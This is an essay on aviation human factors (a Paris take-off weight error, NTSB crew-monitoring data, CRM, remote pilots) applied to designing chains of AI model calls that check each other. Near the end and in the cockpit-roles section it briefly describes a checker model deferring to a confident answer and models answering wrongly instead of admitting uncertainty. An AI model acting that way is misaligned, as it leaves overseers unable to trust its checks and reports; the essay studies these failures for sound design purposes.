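The co-pilot added up the weights in his head and got 243 tonnes instead of 343. He entered 243 in his tool. The captain worked out 343 correctly from the flight plan, but then entered 243 in his own tool. The two tools produced the same speeds, so the cross-check passed. The investigators could not establish why both men entered the same wrong number. In two similar incidents, in 2009 and 2013, one pilot had mentioned a wrong weight and the other had used it.

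The flight management computer had the right weight, and it calculated speeds about 20 knots higher. The captain noticed the difference, but the crew blamed it on the ongoing refuelling and put off entering the speeds until that had finished. More fuel could only raise the computer's speeds, so waiting would not have removed the difference. Later those speeds disappeared from the display, and nobody understood why.

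When the final load figures arrived, the co-pilot redid the sum on paper, got 241.5 tonnes instead of 341.5, and said this was consistent with 243. BEA suggests that expecting a result near 243 interfered with his arithmetic. The captain compared the load sheet with the flight computer and found them consistent because both were correct, but nobody compared them with the incorrect figures of 241.5 and 243 tonnes.

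After a relief pilot called for full thrust, the aircraft left the ground sluggishly and crossed the far end of the runway at about 170 feet. Nobody was hurt. The co-pilot had told the others before departure that the aircraft was heavy, and both he and the captain said afterwards that they knew roughly which speeds went with which weights. Every device had stored its numbers unchanged, and the crew knew enough to doubt those numbers but did not use that knowledge.

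Reliable storage can even cause errors. Berman and colleagues recount the 2004 crash of a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax, Canada, which killed all seven people aboard. The crew's laptop had apparently kept the weight from the previous take-off, 240,000 kilograms, when the planned weight was now 353,000. A tool that stored nothing between flights would have forced somebody to enter a new figure, though that figure could also have been wrong. At Melbourne in 2009, an Emirates pilot entered 262 tonnes instead of 362, and the Australian investigator, the ATSB, found that later checks did not catch the error. The aircraft, with 275 people aboard, struck its tail and overran the runway before it became airborne.

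### What a written handover could carry

If a stateless call had to take over from one of these pilots with only a note, some of what the pilot knows would transfer easily. A model can learn in training what a speed card is for and why a low speed is dangerous, and a sentence in the note can cover the rest of this knowledge.

The note can also record what the crew agreed a few minutes ago, and may well preserve it better than a pilot's memory would. In another case from Berman and colleagues, a pilot noticed that the fuel was in the wrong tanks, meant to have it corrected, forgot, and took off in a nose-heavy aircraft. A written list of open questions would still have included the fuel problem. But the note has to contain more than the conclusion. "Weight 243 tonnes, both pilots agree" would have passed on the Paris error and made it look checked. A useful note would add that the co-pilot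 did the sum in his head, that the flight computer's speeds were 20 knots higher, and that somebody must explain the difference before take-off.

Someone can write a note like that only after noticing something odd. The co-pilot would have written "consistent" after his second sum. People who share no memory and have only each other's notes have the same problem, which is one reason to give the next call the original figures as well as the summary. Forgetting would help here, because a call that added up the load sheet without 243 in its input could not be biased towards that figure.

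The ability to spot an implausible weight is the hardest to put in writing. Part of it can be written as a rule that an ordinary program can apply, such as "stop if the weight is below 330 tonnes". After the 2013 incident, the airline involved adopted a system that warns the crew when a weight is clearly wrong. Applying such a rule takes no memory or understanding, but somebody has to foresee the error it is meant to catch.

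Pilots seem to catch many errors that nobody foresaw. Berman and colleagues studied 112 errors from voluntary reports. Only 20 were caught in time, and 13 of those reports gave enough detail to show how. Two were caught by prescribed checks and 11 by pilots making extra checks on their own initiative. The numbers are small, and pilots are probably more likely to report a clever catch than a routine one. BEA also warns that pilots' feel for the right magnitudes fades as they leave more of the calculation to precise tools, so the external memory that saves them effort may slowly weaken their ability to question it.

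A language model may well have learned what a loaded 777 weighs, as the pilots in Paris had, but a designer would have to test whether a call uses that knowledge when its input doesn't include a question about the weight. Adding that question to every input is easy, but it works better on some errors than on others. One pilot in the sample received a take-off decision speed of minus 35 knots over a data link and saw at once that it was absurd. The pilot worried more that the system might have sent 122 when the normal figure was 145. Any range check would reject minus 35, but 122 looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know what speed that aircraft needs at that weight.

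## Thirty-seven airline accidents: familiarity, rank and speaking up

When a wrong number looks plausible, the best protection in a cockpit is often the other pilot, who has to notice the error and say so. Hutchins watched crews that managed this, and the navy teams caught nearly all their mistakes, so neither case shows how such a check fails. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the U.S. federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). In 31 of them, a crew member failed to catch or challenge a colleague's error.

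The accidents are relevant to two of the differences between crews and call trees. Many of the pilots had barely flown together, so they had little shared memory. Their fixed ranks also seem to have affected who spoke up.

### What the Board counted

US airlines flying larger aircraft had 293 accidents in those years. The Board carried out major investigations of 75, and in 37 of these it named the crew's actions as a cause or a contributing factor. The study covers only those 37, so it leaves out every flight on which a colleague caught a pilot's mistake and the plane landed safely.

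The Board's analysts listed from the records each specific action that a crew member performed wrongly or inadequately, or failed to perform. They left out errors of perception, memory and reasoning because, as NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) explains, these rarely leave a trace in the wreckage. They found 302 errors, with a median of seven per accident. Of these, 232 were primary errors, which did not depend on anyone else's mistake. The other 70 were failures of monitoring or challenging, in which a pilot should have caught another pilot's error but did not.

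The data can't be used to conclude that crews missed about 30 per cent of primary errors, the figure that comes from dividing 70 by 232. Colleagues challenged some of the other 162, but for others the records had too little detail to tell whether anyone did. When several similar errors came close together, the analysts linked the failure to challenge them to only one.

The missed errors were mostly serious. The Board had already named 53 of the 70 as causes of the accidents and another 12 as contributing factors. In 19 accidents, a crew member failed to speak up after the last causal error, when a challenge was often the crew's final chance to avoid the crash. The errors were serious partly because the Board studied accidents, and an error caught in time seldom causes one. These cases show that monitoring can fail when it matters most, but we can't estimate from them how often it does.

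The Board also could not tell whether a silent pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet. Seifert and Hutchins, studying navy ships, identified access, knowledge, attention and perspective as the conditions for detecting an error, but a first officer (the co-pilot) can meet all four and still not speak up.

### First flights together

The Board could establish whether the captain and first officer were on their first day together for only 15 of the 37 accidents, and 11 of those happened on the pair's first day. It had information about first flights for 16 accidents, seven of which happened on the pair's first flight together.

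Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how often ordinary crews are new to each other, so the Board asked four airlines how long their pairings had lasted, on average, during a month in 1993. If a pairing lasts for *n* flights, one flight in *n* is its first. Likewise, if it lasts for *n* days, one day in *n* is its first.

| | First flight together | First day together |
|---|---|---|
| Accident crews, where known | 44% (7 of 16) | 73% (11 of 15) |
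| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | No figure |
| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | No figure |

Even at the small passenger airline's rates, one would expect fewer than two of 16 accidents to happen on a first flight, and four or five of 15 on a first day.

The missing data could overturn the result for first days, but not the one for first flights. If none of the crews without data was new, first flights would account for 7 of the 37 accidents, or 19 per cent, which is still above the figure for any of the four airlines. First days would account for 11, or 30 per cent, which is no more than the small passenger airline's normal rate.

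Some of the apparent effect of unfamiliarity may also be due to inexperience. Where the Board had data, more than half the first officers were in their first year in that job at the airline. A new first officer has presumably flown with few of the airline's captains, so some unfamiliar crews may have done badly because the first officer was new to the job.

*Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, by Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, covers 50 major accidents from 1991 to 2010. Of the 46 with data, 25 (54 per cent) happened on the first day of the crew's current pairing. Of the 24 for which earlier pairings were known, 11 (46 per cent) involved pilots who had never been paired before. The paper's conclusion wrongly gives this second figure as 54 per cent, which is the share who had been paired before. The researchers suggest that low familiarity may raise accident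 rates, but they had no figures for ordinary flights to compare.

Boss and colleagues included accidents for which investigators had not faulted the pilots, which gave them a comparison that the NTSB lacked. If new crews crash because they work together badly, first days together should be more common among accidents that the pilots helped to cause. Boss and colleagues found almost no difference between the two groups. The sample is small, but this result is a good reason to be less confident that unfamiliarity explains the NTSB's figures.

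### Two simulator studies that point different ways

Simulators avoid some of these problems because researchers can give every crew the same flight. Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986), in *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, set out to study fatigue for NASA. Twenty volunteer airline crews flew a realistic trip in which an unexpected mechanical fault greatly increased their workload. Half flew it two to three hours after three days of busy short-haul duty, and the other half flew it after at least three days off duty.

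The crews who came straight from duty were more tired, as expected, but an expert observer rated their performance as generally better. They also talked to each other more.

The study's abstract does not mention familiarity. That explanation appears in remarks by the NASA researchers quoted on a blog, Isegoria. Most of the tired crews had just spent three days working as a team, while the rested pilots normally had not flown together recently. When the researchers reanalysed the results, recent flying together mattered far more than fatigue. The NTSB also describes the experiment as a comparison of familiar and unfamiliar crews, and says that the familiar ones made fewer serious errors. (John Lauber, one of the study's authors, was a member of the Board when it adopted the 1994 report.)

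The explanation is plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it. The researchers grouped crews by duty schedule, so crews that had just flown together for three days also had three days of recent flying practice, which may account for some of the benefit.

The result also doesn't show that tiredness is harmless. Flynn-Evans and Hilditch (2026) point out in *NASA Study Highlights Short Haul Pilot Fatigue Issues* that fatigue impairs attention and decision-making, and that few studies have examined it in short-haul flying. In the accidents the NTSB studied, six crews in which both pilots had been awake for a relatively long time averaged 12.2 errors, against 8.7 for six crews in which both had been awake for less time. If familiarity did help the crews in the simulator, its benefit had to outweigh the harm from fatigue.

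*Crew resource management* (Barker, Clothier and colleagues, 1996) tested familiarity more directly, with US Air Force tanker crews. Nine were fixed crews, whose members were paired indefinitely, and eight were formed crews, put together for a short time. All flew the same simulated mission, which included an emergency. The fixed crews made more minor errors, 4.4 per mission against 2.6 for the formed crews. The researchers found no difference in major errors or in how the crews worked together. They suggested that crews may get worse when their members know each other too well.

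Both results could be right. Three days together may teach pilots each other's habits, while a long pairing may lead them to check each other less carefully. But neither study followed crews from their first day through a long pairing, so this explanation is a guess fitted to two results. Barker and colleagues also compared several kinds of performance and found a difference in only one, with a p-value of 0.036. With so few crews, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a real difference in major errors.

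### What strangers already have in common

Any added risk from pilots being strangers is small in absolute terms. Boss and colleagues count 747 accidents in more than 139 million US airline departures from 1991 to 2010. If 2.8 per cent of those departures were a pairing's first flight together, the lowest of the NTSB's estimates, there were nearly four million such flights, and almost all must have ended safely.

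They can do so because airlines standardise much of what pilots would otherwise have to learn about each other. GAO's *Human Factors* (1997), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a procedure for changing altitude. The pilot making the change announces the new altitude and keeps pointing at the altitude indicator until the other pilot also points at it and repeats the figure. Two pilots who have just met can do this as well as two who know each other well. Each knows what should happen next, so a missing reply is a sign of trouble.

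Other procedures specify when a pilot should object. Airlines set points on the approach, such as 500 feet above the ground, at which the speed, rate of descent and wing settings must be within stated limits. If they aren't, the crew should break off the landing and climb away to try again, which is called a go-around. The limits are the same for every captain, and both pilots learned them before they met, so the monitoring pilot doesn't need to know whether this captain usually flies a little fast.

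Crews therefore need relatively little shared memory if they have shared training and a current record of the flight. Stateless calls, like pilots flying together for the first time, have no memory of working together, but calls that use the same weights share even more training than two pilots do. A designer can also require something like a callout, in which each call repeats the figure it received before using it. This would catch a figure that was copied wrongly, but not one that was already wrong.

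A procedure can't teach someone what is normal for a particular colleague. A first officer who has flown with a captain for three days may realise that an unusually quiet captain is confused. In a call tree, notes on how earlier calls behaved could supply some of this knowledge. But familiarity may instead help because people find it easier to object to someone they know, and in that case the calls might not need a substitute for it. The accident data can't distinguish between these explanations.

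### Why a first officer may say nothing

Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, so each flies about half the time. The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents the NTSB studied, or 81 per cent.

The Board considered ordinary reasons why the captain might have been flying. Captains normally steer the aircraft on the ground, may keep difficult weather for themselves, and sometimes take over when things go wrong. Fifteen accidents remained after excluding all those in which such a circumstance might have put the captain at the controls, and the captain was flying in 13 of them. If each pilot were equally likely to be flying, the captain would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents about once in 270 times. Even so, the Board said it could not draw any conclusion from this finding alone.

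First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures to monitor or challenge. They were usually the monitoring pilot, so roughly that share is to be expected, and the number alone is not evidence of timidity. The kinds of error they let pass are more revealing. Tactical decisions, such as pressing on with a bad approach, made up 22 per cent of all primary errors but 40 per cent of the unchallenged ones. Procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist, made up 31 per cent of primary errors but only 16 per cent of the unchallenged ones.

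If the captain forgets a switch, a first officer who notices can point it out, and there is nothing to argue about. Objecting to a decision is harder because the captain may have a good reason for it and the objection may sound like a challenge to the captain's authority. In these accidents, captains made 49 of the 51 bad tactical decisions.

Many of these decisions were also failures to act, which give a colleague no clear moment to object. Suppose an aircraft is coming in too fast. The captain may be about to correct it at 1,000 feet, and may still be about to at 800 feet. A first officer who waits out of politeness can have the same reason to wait again a few seconds later. Of the 28 tactical errors that nobody challenged, 20 were failures to act.

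Fixed limits on the approach are meant to end this waiting, but they don't always do so. The Board identified 16 failures by captains to make a go-around, in ten accidents. In eight of the failures, the approach was already outside the limits. The limits required a go-around, but one of the pilots still had to call for it.

### What later work on roles found

Boss and colleagues did not find the same pattern. The captain had been assigned to fly in only 22 (45 per cent) of the 49 accidents for which they had data. They recorded the original assignment, so a flight on which the captain took over still counted as the first officer's. They also included accidents that were not the pilots' fault. Both choices would tend to weaken the pattern, but a sample of 49 could also differ from the NTSB's by chance.

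Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, support the NTSB with a much larger count from a worldwide database covering 2000 to 2020. The captain was flying in 597, or 71 per cent, of the 841 accidents and incidents where they could tell who was flying. Among events that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair, the share was 80 per cent.

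Some of those captains had taken the controls from the first officer, or joined in, during the flight. When Becker and Ayton reassigned all 107 such events to the first officer, captains were still flying in 58 per cent. To test the assumption that each pilot flies half the time, they also looked at collisions with birds and other animals, which should not depend on who is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of 30 such events. The sample is too small to confirm an even split, but this result would be unlikely if captains flew 71 per cent of the time.

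Missing records are a bigger worry. Becker and Ayton could identify the flying pilot in only 37 per cent of 2,293 suitable events, because investigators don't have to record who was flying. If investigators record this more often when the captain was flying, the estimate is too high.

A real excess would not prove that first officers keep quiet. Earlier reviewers, whom Becker and Ayton cite, give three possible reasons for it:

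- **Workload.** A captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying.
- **Experience.** First officers tend to have less of it, so they may not notice that something is wrong.
- **Status.** First officers may notice but hesitate to object.

One experiment comes close to separating workload from the other two. Behrend and Dehais, whose work Becker and Ayton describe, put 62 airline pilots through a simulated landing in which company rules required a go-around. Only about half chose one. Captains and first officers did not differ significantly when they were flying, but among the pilots who were monitoring, significantly more captains than first officers called for a go-around. First officers who were flying evidently recognised the problem about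 as often as captains did, so ignorance is a less convincing explanation for first officers' silence when monitoring. A difference in experience could still explain it, because monitoring is a separate skill.

If captains monitor better, it might be safer to let first officers do more of the flying. At least one major European airline adopted a procedure in which the first officer flies the descent and approach while the captain watches, much as the evaluator does on a navy bridge. Captains under pressure tend to take control instead. Becker and Ayton found that the captain took over from the first officer in 52 of the 55 announced changes of control in their events. They suggest that captains may not trust first officers enough, or may feel obliged to act because they are accountable for the flight.

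### Teaching pilots to object

In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died. According to Becker and Ayton, investigators found that the captain's suppression of concerns raised by other crew members contributed to the accident. That accident and others like it led to crew resource management (CRM), training in how crews communicate, divide work and make decisions. Some airlines introduced it in the early 1980s, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required it for all airline pilots from March 1998.

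CRM trains both captains and the crew members under them. GAO describes captains practising pre-take-off briefings on what the crew will do if they have to abort, and crew members learning to question an order when they have information that it is wrong. A first officer who objects is then doing what the airline has asked for, and the captain has had the same training. The captain still outranks the first officer, but the first officer should risk less personally by objecting.

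Classroom lessons are not enough to get crew members to speak up. The FAA reported that pilots' attitudes improved after an introductory course but tended to slip back without regular refreshers. The NTSB wanted crews to practise objecting in simulators, but noted that if the flying pilot performs well, the other pilot has nothing to challenge. It therefore proposed that the flying pilot sometimes make a deliberate mistake, while admitting that this might teach bad habits. The same method would suit a model call that checks work, since a designer can plant errors in its input and count how many it reports.

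Whether CRM prevents accidents is harder to establish. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) noted that people had been asking since 1979 whether the training worked. US airlines had 747 accidents in 139 million departures, so a single airline would have to wait many years to see a difference in its own record. Aircraft, weather forecasts and air traffic control would all have changed in the meantime.

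GAO examined 169 accidents at the ten largest US airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30 per cent of them, and in nearly a third of those GAO found that the crew had not followed CRM principles properly. This shows that poor teamwork is common in accidents, but testing whether training reduces it would require comparing trained and untrained crews. GAO also found that the FAA gave detailed guidance on teaching CRM only for a newer training programme, which eight of the ten airlines had joined. Its guidance for traditional training was vague, and airlines following it taught CRM in different ways, so CRM training was hard to evaluate as a single treatment.

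Becker and Ayton conclude that training has not fixed the problem and that airlines should change the roles themselves. The share of accidents and incidents in their study that happened with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020, despite mandatory training and a campaign to improve monitoring that included renaming the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring". This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the share doesn't measure how often accidents happen. If CRM prevented some accidents with captains flying and even more with first officers flying, flying would become safer while the captain's share went up. Airline accident rates did fall over the longer period, for many reasons. On this evidence, CRM probably changes what crews say to each other, at least for a while, but its effect on accidents is unknown.

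### The same roles create the check and weaken it

Removing fixed roles would not make cockpits safer. In December 1990, a DC-9 crew in Detroit taxied onto an active runway in poor visibility, and a Boeing 727 taking off hit their aircraft. The NTSB included in its probable cause a virtual reversal of roles between the DC-9's pilots, which led to their failure to stop. Without an assigned monitor, each pilot can assume the other is watching, or both can work on the same problem while nobody watches the aircraft.

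Making the captain the monitor does not always help either, because the captain's rank can make a mistaken order hard to resist, as it did on an airliner approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994. The first officer was flying and the captain was monitoring. When the wind suddenly changed, the captain, who could not see the ground and had apparently become disoriented, ordered "down, push it down". GAO cites the NTSB's finding that the first officer should have questioned this order but did not. The aircraft crashed and 37 people died.

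Fixed roles therefore both create checks and suppress them. One pilot is assigned to monitor, but if that pilot also has the lower rank, it is harder for them to act on what they see. Monitoring and rank are difficult to separate in a cockpit because somebody must have the final say when there is no time to argue, and because first officers need years of experience before they become captains.

A call tree has neither constraint. A designer can assign one call to check another's answer without making the checker junior, and can have the program stop whenever the checker reports a problem. This removes the career risk and awkwardness of contradicting a superior. It doesn't guarantee that the checker will report problems, because a model trained on human writing may have learned to defer to a confident answer even when disagreeing carries no penalty.

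## Pilots who fly from the ground: removing danger and bodily feedback

A first officer who kept quiet during a bad landing risked his own life along with everyone else's. Even so, in most of the accidents the NTSB studied, a crew member let a colleague's error pass. The personal risk may still have led crews to prevent many other accidents, but it is hard to tell how many because everyone in the study was aboard.

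Remotely piloted aircraft are the nearest thing to a natural test of removing danger from a crew's work. The crew does a similar job from the ground, where a crash can't hurt them, though it can still damage their careers and reputations. But they also can't feel the aircraft move, hear its engine or look out of a side window, and every command has to travel by radio. If remote crews crash more often, any of these differences could be the reason.

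### How a ground crew flies

Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a report for the FAA, describes the five main unmanned aircraft then in US military service. The Air Force's Predator was most like an ordinary aircraft. Its pilot sat in a ground control station with a joystick and rudder pedals and looked ahead through a camera with a 30-degree field of view.

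Crews of the other four mostly gave the aircraft instructions instead of flying it by hand. A pilot of the Army's Shadow chose an altitude, heading and speed from computer menus, and an automatic system landed the aircraft. During the landing the crew could not see the Shadow or receive pictures from it, so an observer outside had to tell them when it had touched down so that they could stop the engine. Planners programmed the whole flight of the Air Force's Global Hawk in advance, and its crew mainly watched.

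The Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer needed an extra pilot for take-off and landing. This external pilot stood outside with a control box like those hobbyists use for model aircraft. He could see the aircraft directly, but its left and right were reversed from his point of view when it flew towards him.

Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher, told Flight Safety Australia that remote pilots may not know that their aircraft is flying through turbulence, heavy rain or hail. They can't smell smoke or feel a storm shaking the airframe. A pilot on board senses these warnings directly, but a remote pilot gets them only if a sensor detects them, the control station is designed to display them, and the pilot looks at the display. A model call also depends largely on the system around it to detect problems and include them in its input.

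The radio link adds a delay. A signal relayed by a satellite 36,000 kilometres up takes about a quarter of a second each way, so the pilot sees the effect of a command at least half a second after giving it. At the Predator's cruising speed of 70 knots, the aircraft covers about 18 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters at high altitude but could matter a great deal just above a runway. The link can also fail, leaving the pilot with no control.

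### Shares of accidents and rates of accidents

Williams sorted military accident records by cause. An accident could have several causes, so the shares for one aircraft can add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Aircraft | Dates of accidents | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 1989–2004 | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) |
| Shadow | 1989–2004 | 24 | 5 (21%) | 16 (67%), including 6 failures of the automatic landing system |
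| Pioneer | 1986–2002 | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) |
| Predator | 1999–2003 | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) |
| Global Hawk | 1999–2003 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The Air Force figures cover only the most serious accidents, while the others include minor ones, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, the share of accidents involving human factors ranged from 21 to 67 per cent, and since none of these crews was in danger, something other than the absence of danger must explain most of that range.

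Williams cites estimates that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of crewed-aircraft accidents. The lower shares in the table do not mean that remote crews make fewer mistakes. The Pioneer, for example, broke down so often that human error made up a small share of its accidents. It had about 239 accidents in a little over 20,000 flight hours, or roughly 1,200 per 100,000 hours. Human factors were involved in 28 per cent of them, or about 340 per 100,000 hours. (These rates are approximate, because the hours and the accidents don't cover exactly the same years.)

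Accident rates also vary widely among aircraft with nobody aboard. By the early 2010s, the Predator had a lifetime rate of 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, and its larger successor, the MQ-9, had 4.58. A few years later, estimates for small civilian drones were around 300 losses per 100,000 hours. The definitions of a mishap and a loss differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

El Safany and Bromfield (2025), in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, cite a US Department of Defense estimate that drones (UAVs, or uncrewed aerial vehicles) may have up to 30 times as many accidents as crewed aircraft. That figure is an upper limit, and such comparisons usually set a cheap machine against an expensive one.

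According to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, human error accounted for 40 per cent of mishaps with one type of unmanned aircraft, the Shadow, in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17 per cent in the previous three years. A change in personal danger can't explain the rise, because the crews were equally safe in both periods. Flying hours fell over the same period, so lack of practice is a plausible explanation.

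Later civil and international figures are also mixed. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) examined 77 accidents to medium and large drones over 12 years and found a human factor among the causes of 42, or 55 per cent. El Safany and Bromfield read all 64 reports by British investigators on drone accidents from April 2015 to July 2021 and found that errors in design and manufacturing were the leading cause, in 22 cases.

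In 35 of those 64 British cases, nobody tried to recover the aircraft. Some pilots may have had nothing to try, because the researchers' definition of losing control includes drones that stopped responding to commands. Many of the pilots were also beginners, with a median of 10.5 hours on the type of drone they were flying. The lack of recovery attempts therefore doesn't establish that pilots cared less because they were in no danger.

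### Reversed controls, poor displays and bad handovers

External pilots' mistakes in take-off or landing accounted for 10 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents and 53 of the Pioneer's 68. Williams attributes these mistakes at least partly to the reversed controls. These pilots watched the aircraft directly, so a narrow camera view did not cause the mistakes. The Shadow avoided the problem by using a launcher and landing automatically, but the landing system failed in a quarter of its accidents.

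Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force researcher whose analysis Williams summarises, found that investigators discussed problems with the Predator ground station's controls and displays in 89 per cent of the aircraft's accidents, and named them as a cause in 44 per cent of those. Turning off the autopilot required going through four menus. This took about seven seconds, in which the aircraft travels about 250 metres at 70 knots. The pilot's main display did not show whether the autopilot was on. One key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the sequence for cutting the engine.

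Ground crews can also hand an aircraft from one control station to another in flight, which airline crews never do. One Predator crew did the handover steps in the wrong order, which switched off the engine and the stability system, and the aircraft dived into the ground. During a Coast Guard test of another drone, the new station had a fuel switch in the wrong position, so the engine stopped as soon as that station took control. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine.

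The strangest handover involved two Shadows. After the first crashed, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the aircraft's antenna was broken, so the command never arrived. The crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land. Because the station's software was still waiting for the first aircraft to acknowledge the command, it sent the command to the second one, which also crashed.

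As with the Halifax crew's laptop, reliable storage helped cause the crash, because the station kept the command and the crew had no clear sign that it was still active. In the Coast Guard case, by contrast, the new station needed the old one's fuel switch setting. Designers of call trees also have to decide which information to pass on and which to discard, and they can easily make the wrong choice about an unfinished instruction.

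Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, later examined three kinds of control problems: reversed controls, handovers and automation. The 2004 counts have no separate category for radio delay, so we cannot tell how many accidents it caused.

The effect of missing sensation is just as hard to count, though an accident in November 2000 shows how it could matter. Ground handling had damaged the antennas of a Navy Fire Scout drone helicopter, and its altimeter read 2 feet when it was hovering at 500. When the crew commanded it to land, it descended two feet, registered that it was on the ground and shut down its engine. Anyone on board could have seen that it was still far above the ground. The navy plotter's third bearing gives similar protection because it is independent of the faulty reading, and the Fire Scout apparently had no equivalent check.

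The lack of danger to pilots may matter most for reliability, but through the aircraft's design rather than the pilots' behavior. Williams cites a Pentagon report which found that saving money mattered more for unmanned aircraft than for crewed ones. Some unmanned aircraft had wooden propellers and less watertight sealing, which left them more vulnerable to rain. A Shadow drone cost about $325,000. People who would never put a pilot in such an aircraft may reasonably accept losing the aircraft occasionally. The low price also led the military to investigate crashes in less detail, so there is less evidence about what the crews did.

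### Shared fate

The argument that remote pilots are less careful because they can't be hurt is called "shared fate". Joslin's *Remote pilots and 'shared fates'* addresses proposals for airliners to carry one pilot, with a backup pilot on the ground who would decide how much risk the passengers should take without sharing it. Joslin says accident reports show remote pilots with a detached attitude that led to unnecessary and risky manoeuvres. In one military transcript, a crew member says, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky."

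The line is weak evidence. Joslin chose a few transcripts from crashes and did not compare them with recordings of pilots in the air, who may also sound calm when an aircraft is going down. A detached remark also doesn't show that the speaker would have flown differently if they had been on board.

Joslin's better evidence comes from simulated movement. When researchers gave remote pilots motion cues, the pilots manoeuvred less aggressively. Joslin describes this as a sensation of shared fate. But a moving seat also lets pilots feel how sharply the aircraft is turning, and it puts them in no more danger than a fixed seat. The experiments therefore support missing sensation as an explanation for aggressive manoeuvring at least as well as they support missing danger.

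The accident classifications can't settle the question. Grindley and colleagues used a standard scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, and failures of supervision and organisation. Joslin points out that the scheme doesn't directly cover shared fate. Grindley and colleagues found that pilots' decision errors were associated with "adverse mental state", but that category would cover indifference as well as states such as tiredness and distraction.

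These data can't isolate the effect of a personal stake. That would require comparing crews who fly the same aircraft with the same view, controls and sensations, some on board and others on the ground. Until somebody does that, the higher accident rate of unmanned aircraft is not evidence for or against the claim that crews need to be in danger to be reliable.

Danger could also make pilots perform worse. Frightened people tend to concentrate on the most obvious threat and act before thinking, whereas a pilot in a quiet room can read the checklist or ask a colleague. But remote pilots can also focus too narrowly. DroneLife (2026) describes "attention tunneling", in which an overloaded remote pilot concentrates on one thing, such as the camera picture, while the battery runs down. According to the article, not sharing the aircraft's fate makes the problem worse, but a heavy workload can cause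 it even in a pilot who is neither afraid nor indifferent.

Sharing the passengers' fate gives a pilot a reason to keep them safe only if the pilot wants to live. Joslin makes an exception for the Germanwings crash, in which a pilot killed himself and everyone else aboard. Someone on the ground might have prevented that crash by taking control of the plane.

People can also care about outcomes that don't endanger them. Robotic Warfare Blog (2024), a weak source, reports that surveys of US Air Force remote crews have repeatedly found symptoms of post-traumatic stress. It attributes the strain to the crews' close view, through video and audio, of what happens on the ground. That suggests the crews care about people, which is different from taking care of the aircraft, but it still counts against the idea that physical distance makes people indifferent.

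### Telling a model that much is at stake

A model call can't be in danger as a pilot can, but a designer can write into its input that a great deal depends on the answer. Telling a model "you will earn a bonus" doesn't give it a stake like that of a remote pilot who could lose a licence. But a model trained with penalties for wrong answers may act carefully even though it gains and loses nothing when it answers.

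In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sentence promising payment is enough to improve a model's performance. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting zeros in a grid. Each model did each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Models told that there was no payment got 68.1 per cent of answers right, and models told that they would earn $0.50 for each correct answer got 68.6 per cent. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either. The models had plenty of room to improve, since their average score on the sudokus was only 25 per cent.

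Belotti and colleagues go too far in concluding that language models always make their maximum effort. They capped the length of each response, including reasoning, so a model that would have worked longer for money had little room to do so. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), discouraging wording reliably reduced both effort and performance, while encouraging wording had mixed effects across models. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports strong associations between threats and changes in three models' performance, but its design could not establish cause. For a designer, avoiding careless prompts probably matters more than writing dramatic ones.

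Stakes can also be facts about the task instead of incentives for the model. A wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong film title, so a sensible answer may depend on which is involved. *ContextAdapt* (2026) found that models acted appropriately in 93.7 per cent of high-stakes scenarios and 83.4 per cent of low-stakes ones, but in one comparison Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 per cent at low stakes to 30 per cent at high stakes. The researchers suggest that models disclose information more readily when the consequences look serious, which is sometimes inappropriate.

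When the stakes are high, it would often be most useful for a call tree to admit uncertainty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that a right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost a stated penalty. If the chance of being right is *p* and the penalty is *λ*, answering earns *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). Answering is therefore worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence when the penalty is one point, and only above about 99 per cent when it is 100 points.

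The models typically declined to answer less than 1 per cent of questions, whatever the penalty, and got more than 10 per cent of their answers wrong. At a penalty of 100 points, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10 per cent of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question, so it would do better to say "I don't know" every time.

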